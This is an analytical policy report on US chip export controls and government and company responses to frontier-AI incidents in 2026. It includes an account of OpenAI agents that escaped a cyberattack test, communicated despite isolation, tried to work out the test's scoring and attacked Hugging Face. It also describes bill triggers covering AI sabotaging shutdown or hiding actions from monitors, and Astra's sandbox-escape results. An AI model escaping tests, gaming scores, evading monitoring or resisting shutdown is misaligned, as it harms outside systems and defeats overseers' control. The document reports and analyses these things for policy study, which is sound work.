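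A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia or Singapore and use it over the internet, without the chip entering China. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the wording did not clearly cover rental, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

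The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that Chinese AI companies were renting restricted chips, and BIS asked for comments on this gap in its controls when it revised them that October. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office a year later.

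In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule that directly restricts rental, 37 months after first asking the public about the problem and 44 months after the newspaper report. The rule took effect on 19 November, four days after BIS announced it, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future restrictions. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements.

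The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is little more than a third of the computing power DeepSeek used for V3. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them. It might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, which would be inconvenient for training one large model but not for running many copies of a finished one.

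BIS now argues that the October 2023 wording banned rental all along. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, or with its support for a bill, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that would give it power over remote access. For three years, BIS either failed to enforce a ban or left open a gap that it could have closed by issuing rules without consultation.

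Disagreement inside the government probably caused some of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Other departments and the White House can hold up a rule even when Congress has delegated the power to make it.

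### Megaspeed and the evidence of smuggling

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers. The Department of Commerce began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June they inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. This timeline comes from a joint statement that the Departments of Justice and Commerce published on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026), as reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

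BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, effective that day. This was at least 22 months after BIS opened the investigation and about 17 months after the inspection. Twenty-five days before the listing, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Other officials disagreed about the evidence, according to CNN reporting cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

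BIS may add a company to the Entity List without proving smuggling if the company poses a significant risk of acting against US security interests. It cited only such a risk when it listed Megaspeed. BIS did not claim in the listing rule that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the government has not announced charges against it.

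Investigators sometimes delay listing a suspect to avoid alerting it. That could explain a delay before June 2025, but not afterwards, because Megaspeed knew about the investigation once agents had inspected it and interviewed its chief executive. The department says it followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, saying it "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS had reportedly added no company to the list since October 2025, so the delay was not limited to Megaspeed, and the trade truce with China may have contributed to it.

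Critics also questioned how much the listing would achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noted that BIS had left out a footnote that extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing American technology. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but a separate rule already covers such chips wherever they are made, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Any gap is therefore likely to be in less powerful products.

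There is evidence of smuggling well beyond this case. The Departments of Justice and Commerce say that under Trump, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, a data centre used by China Telecom contained Nvidia B300 chips, which American companies may not sell to China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can directly count the chips that investigators miss.

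BIS can ban a sale in a day, but enforcing the ban takes far longer. Tracing a chip through several resellers requires inspectors and the cooperation of foreign police, and it often takes more than a year.

### What the reversals cost

The last column of the table below measures time from the decision. The government keeps most licensing decisions confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell when it first refused a license under a new control.

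| Action | Signal | Decision | Binding effect | Signal to binding effect | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Nvidia | A100 on sale, May 2020 | 26 August 2022 | Same day | 27 months | General rule, 6 weeks |
| First chip rule | A100 on sale, May 2020 | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 29 months | A800 announced, 1 month |
| Revised chip rule | A800 announced, November 2022 | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 12 months | Reports of the H20, 3 weeks |
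| Worldwide licensing | Report of a black market, June 2023 | 13 January 2025 | Never enforced | – | Withdrawal, 4 months |
| H20 restriction | Reports of the H20, November 2023 | 9 April 2025 | Same day | 17 months | Reversal, 3 months |
| H200 permission | Nvidia loses H20 sales, April 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | Nvidia stops sales, within 11 months |
| Rule on rented chips | BIS requests comments, October 2023 | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 37 months | None by 4 December |
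| Megaspeed listing | Investigation opens, 2024 | 23 November 2026 | Same day | At least 22 months | None by 4 December |

Companies had less time to adjust to the controls than officials took to decide on them. Chip designers work years ahead and order manufacturing capacity months in advance, so they cannot easily adapt to a policy that changes within a quarter. After the H20 restriction, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

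*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Leaving China out of its forecasts protects Nvidia from the next policy reversal. The risk of a reversal also gives Chinese buyers a reason not to depend on American chips, which strengthens the case in Beijing for buying from domestic makers such as Huawei.

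The November 2026 rule also disrupted companies that were not its main target. It restricts how factories may supply advanced chips to designers outside a group of approved countries. Designers in Israel, which is not in that group, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An ordinary comment period would have let them raise the problem before the rule took effect, but they now have to ask for a change while it is in force.

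BIS had good reason to revise its thresholds in 2023, because Nvidia had produced a chip that complied with the rule but defeated its purpose. The H20 reversal is harder to defend, since the chip did not change in the 96 days between the restriction and the promise of licences. Companies can prepare more easily for rules that change with the technology than for rules that depend on the state of trade negotiations.

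### Chip limits in the defence bill

Congress is now trying to make parts of this policy harder for an administration to reverse. Separate bills on technology often stall, so supporters want to add three of them to the must-pass annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and it would also limit remote access to advanced chips. A House committee approved the act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but the defence bill that the full House later passed had no comparable limits. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

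The scandal around Nvidia gave the bills new momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them to the final text. Neither chamber had voted on that text by 4 December. The previous year, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips, so the new limits could still be dropped despite committee support.

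The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for about 19 months, since May 2025, and its main requirement was still not in force. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. In November 2026, Nvidia told data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. On 30 November, with the bill close to passing, it announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's software for locating chips.

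If the limits become law, a president will not be able to trade them away in negotiations as easily as an agency rule, and companies will be able to make plans based on them. But Congress will also find it harder to correct a threshold that becomes outdated. Nvidia, for example, has already followed the Blackwell generation named in the chip ban with a more powerful one, Vera Rubin. The Match Act leaves some room for adjustment by having officials negotiate with allies before they impose controls on foreign companies.

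## Washington's response to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took an AI model offline in a single evening by using its export powers, which until then were known mainly for restricting chips. A month later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and no federal law clearly let officials order a developer to shut down agents that had escaped. Officials and members of Congress responded with bills, inquiries, a voluntary accord and a task force, but by 4 December none of these had placed a new binding duty on an AI developer.

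### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell briefed the heads of five of the most important US banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. The recognition lag was close to zero, partly because Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking ability with US officials before announcing it.

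Federal agencies took much longer to get the model. JPMorgan Chase was among the first members of Project Glasswing, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, was not. CISA received full access only in June, about two months after the meeting with the banks, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Even then, the White House had not set clear limits on how the agency could use the model.

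In April, the White House budget office's chief information officer emailed Cabinet departments that the office was setting up protections so they could start using Anthropic's Mythos, Bloomberg reported in the Miami Herald. But Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that the office planned no change in policy on access. By June, agency technology officials were complaining privately that they had no guidance, according to Defense One (2026). Politics probably contributed to the delay, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the administration had tried to ban its products.

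Government supervision of the banks was also shrinking. Bessent had warned the banks within days, but the government had fewer people to check whether they acted. In a 3 June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics said that the Treasury's deregulation had cut the number of bank examiners and weakened their powers over unsafe cyber practices.

### An executive order without licences

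President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, then postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June, 56 days after the meeting with the banks.

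The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks. The Treasury had the same time to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. Officials had until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for getting early access to powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted.

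Developers who joined the framework could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Both versions stated that they did not authorise mandatory licensing. Developers could therefore refuse to take part, although the order set deadlines for federal agencies.

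### How Fable 5 went offline

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. The company had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and had restricted Mythos 5, the same model without some of Fable's safeguards, to vetted organisations. The department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, required Anthropic to end access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic objected but complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

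The department had ordered a restriction on foreigners. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide.

Officials used an "is-informed" letter, as they had in August 2022 to restrict exports of Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications.

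The letter's legal basis was weaker than its immediate effect suggested. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, officials cited a rule on military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but restricted all foreign nationals. They also cited the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use its model, since the user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

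The department could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. But in a similar case, export rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code. BIS had also taken years to restrict rented chips because of similar doubts about cloud computing, yet it restricted access to Fable 5 within days of the model's release.

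The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Kessler said the decision came from the government's own assessment of the risks. Officials did not explain their specific concern in the letter, so Anthropic could not answer it before losing access to its market.

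On 26 June the department let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed, among other conditions, to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither side described any technical change to Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

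The letter also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said that this should not become normal practice. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. This put pressure on developers to follow the framework, even though it was formally voluntary.

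Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at that hearing, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases but wanted a law with a transparent process and a technical basis. A published standard would have taken longer to write, but developers would have known in advance what they had to fix.

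### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, after escaping from a test of how well the company's models could carry out complex cyberattacks. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI discovered its role only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and disclosed it that week.

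OpenAI published a detailed technical report on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published independent reports the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. Members of Congress had introduced their first bills a month before these reports were published.

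In an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the recognition lag was much longer. The access took place on 18 June, but the Australian government did not receive notice until 10 September, 84 days later. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 84 days. The 84 days include the time before anyone noticed the access and any delay between noticing it and telling the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a legal deadline for reports would shorten the second.

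### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

On 23 July, 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped 13 July, before the attack became public, so the sponsors had drafted it for other reasons. The 12 days therefore do not measure how quickly they wrote it. They cited the attack when they introduced the bill, but also complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

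The bill would require large developers to be able to stop their models running, cut off users and shut a model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a developer to take such steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have a company slow a model down or suspend some accounts. The company would have to carry out the order itself and preserve the model and its records, and CISA would check that it had complied.

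Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to determine that at least one of these events had occurred outside structured testing:

- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
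- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. These rights would come too late to prevent a wrongful shutdown, but they are clearer than what Anthropic had in June, because the Export Control Reform Act blocks most lawsuits over export rules. Penalties would be up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules.

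The bill's exception for testing is a serious weakness. Anadolu pointed out that the break-in the sponsors cited began in a test, so it might not have triggered the bill's emergency powers. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The sponsors could remove most of the doubt by stating that an incident counts once a system affects computers outside the test.

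The bill's thresholds leave further gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, the kind of limit that California dropped in its 2025 law. It also applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue threshold could exclude a new model in its first year on sale. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so it could correct these thresholds without another vote in Congress.

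The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let officials act earlier, without waiting for an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that test either. The bill would also require incident reports and independent audits. Crowell & Moring date it to June, but the congressional record listed in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* gives 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act.

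Existing criminal law was a poor substitute for either bill. In June, Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent when a company had not known what its agents were doing.

### Congress in September

On 6 August Lieu said that Congress needed to pass his bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Attention in Congress rose most sharply in the second week of September, two months after the attack. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned on social media that AI could "kill us all in a decade". A flurry of proposals followed on 9 September, many of them reported in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. One representative proposed a federal AI agency, and a senator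 called for urgent safety talks with China. This sudden rise fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of political attention.

The same day, 60 days after the attack began, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a subcommittee he chaired was investigating the attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to the company asking for information. Congressional investigators can obtain documents and testimony, but they cannot order a developer to change its practices.

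An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had also opened an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so its timing does not show how quickly the FTC responded.

The House had only the week of 14 September left before a break lasting until after the November elections. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. But Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, had proposed a special session on AI, and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar said, "It's clear we need to act now and not wait."

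Johnson had a reasonable point about drafting. If Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act in July, the law might not have covered the incident its sponsors cited. But a delay improves a bill only if legislators work on it during that time, and a long recess made hearings and votes harder. Congress could also have separated the simpler proposals from those that needed more thought. A duty to report serious incidents, which California had already enacted, requires fewer predictions about technology than a power to stop a model.

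Even quick action by the House would not have been enough. Trump had earlier supported kill switches, but on 14 September he dismissed calls for a slowdown and described warnings that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax".

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. It relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and left room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called this approach "self-policing". The companies could agree quickly because they took on no legal obligation.

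Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. They are to coordinate federal AI policy, consult companies and the public, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to produce a report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, more than six months after the attack.

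A task force can reduce the confusion that left CISA without guidance on Mythos. This one is also charged with keeping the United States ahead in AI, which may conflict with slowing a company down. Trump gave it no new powers over developers, and he could not have created any without a legal basis.

The table separates official announcements from binding requirements on developers. It shows the number of days from the 7 April meeting with the banks to the executive order, and from 11 July to each later measure.

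| Response | Date | Days from signal | Binding effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on advanced AI | 2 June | 56 | None; it binds federal agencies |
| Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Within days of release | Same day, until 30 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 23 July | 12 | None by 4 December |
| Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | 9 September | 60 | No new rules |
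| Voluntary accord | 29 September | 80 | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 85 | None |

Only the export letter immediately bound a developer, but it concerned access by foreigners, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside an American company. The EU was better placed to respond to such an incident because its AI Act already let officials demand information from OpenAI.

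### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The election moved AI up the agenda but did not remove the main obstacles to a law.

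Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to reach the Senate's 60-vote threshold. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed by the start of the new Congress will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu plans to keep pushing for his bill.

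Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. These changes might attract more Democrats, but losing Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, would make it harder to find the extra votes. As of 4 December, members still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state rules at all.

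They also disagreed about who should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, which would bring together a subject now spread across several committees. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee with the House, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee. A new committee could develop expertise and avoid duplicate hearings, but it would shorten the decision lag only if it could send bills to a vote without the older committees repeating its work.

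House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and is chaired by Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The group plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. As an informal group, it cannot issue subpoenas or write binding rules. It could still help Congress learn of an incident sooner, provided the company involved has noticed it and is willing to talk.

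## AI companies' advance commitments and training pauses

By December 2026 Congress had placed no new duty on AI developers, but several developers had committed years earlier to hold back any of their models that became too dangerous. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. From 2025 onwards, models came close enough to the thresholds in these policies to test the commitments.

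### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has four parts: a dangerous capability that serves as the threshold, a test for that capability, the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, and an action, usually a delay, if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He thought people who disagreed about AI could still agree on such a commitment, because it would require safeguards soon if dangerous models were a year away and little more than testing if they never arrived. A company can also use the threshold to plan ahead, for example by hiring security staff before it needs them.

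Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagined a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross the threshold if its advice gave that user a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stopped determined users from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it, so it would probably have to pause training as the model approached the threshold.

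The test is the hardest part to get right. In an ideal experiment, researchers would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and search engines, then see which group could build a weapon. That experiment would be unsafe. Researchers can use a harmless substitute for the pathogen, but such studies are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most developers relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but one that does well might still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by acting when a model seems to be approaching the threshold.

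He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run, because companies would still race towards large commercial opportunities. He accepted that early promises might need an escape clause that freed a company if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. In his example timeline, companies would first try out their own commitments, and then auditors and standards bodies would get involved. Governments might be able to write regulations based on the results as early as about 2026.

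### What the companies promised

Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. More capable models required stronger protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case.

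OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

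OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

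### The first thresholds

Anthropic first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, 20 months after it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had needed since October 2024 to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. It could no longer do so for chemical and biological weapons, so it added classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tightened security around the model's weights.

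The written trigger worked, and Anthropic did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready. But the promise was also fairly easy to keep, since Anthropic (2026) reports that it could introduce ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. The episode therefore does not show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been a year away.

Better evidence about the threshold did not arrive in time to help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people do biological work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", in which it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. It added safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for other companies or governments to act.

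On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in the cyberattack category, also as a precaution. OpenAI's framework required protection against misuse and theft, which the company could add without pausing. Both companies had tested their models and prepared safeguards before release, so each response lag, measured from release, was zero.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

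The Critical threshold was a harder test because it could stop development as well as release. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, but other work continued under closer monitoring.

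The framework required some of this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached the Critical threshold or was forecast by the company to reach it. But managers decided how much work to stop. The duty to halt development lasts only until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards, so the company could end it by writing its own standard. OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough.

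In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), 11 days after saying that Astra might already be over the threshold.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped from a well-defended browser and took full control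 of an operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. OpenAI also placed tempting targets in a simulated version of the test from which its agents had escaped in July. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, under particular conditions, and had a commercial interest in the results.

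Rollout began on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. The August "cannot rule out" finding therefore caused the delay, and the formal designation added almost nothing. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so ordinary customers did not get them. The extra checks could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

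OpenAI first designated a model Critical 208 days after it first treated one as High, about a third of the time the EU takes on average to pass a law. A company policy can keep up with that pace more easily than a statute can, but it is faster because the same company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result.

### What Anthropic removed from its pause pledge

Anthropic had already weakened its promise before Astra. Earlier versions of its policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that requirement with narrower ones that depend on competitors.

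Anthropic now commits to a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when a race is most dangerous.

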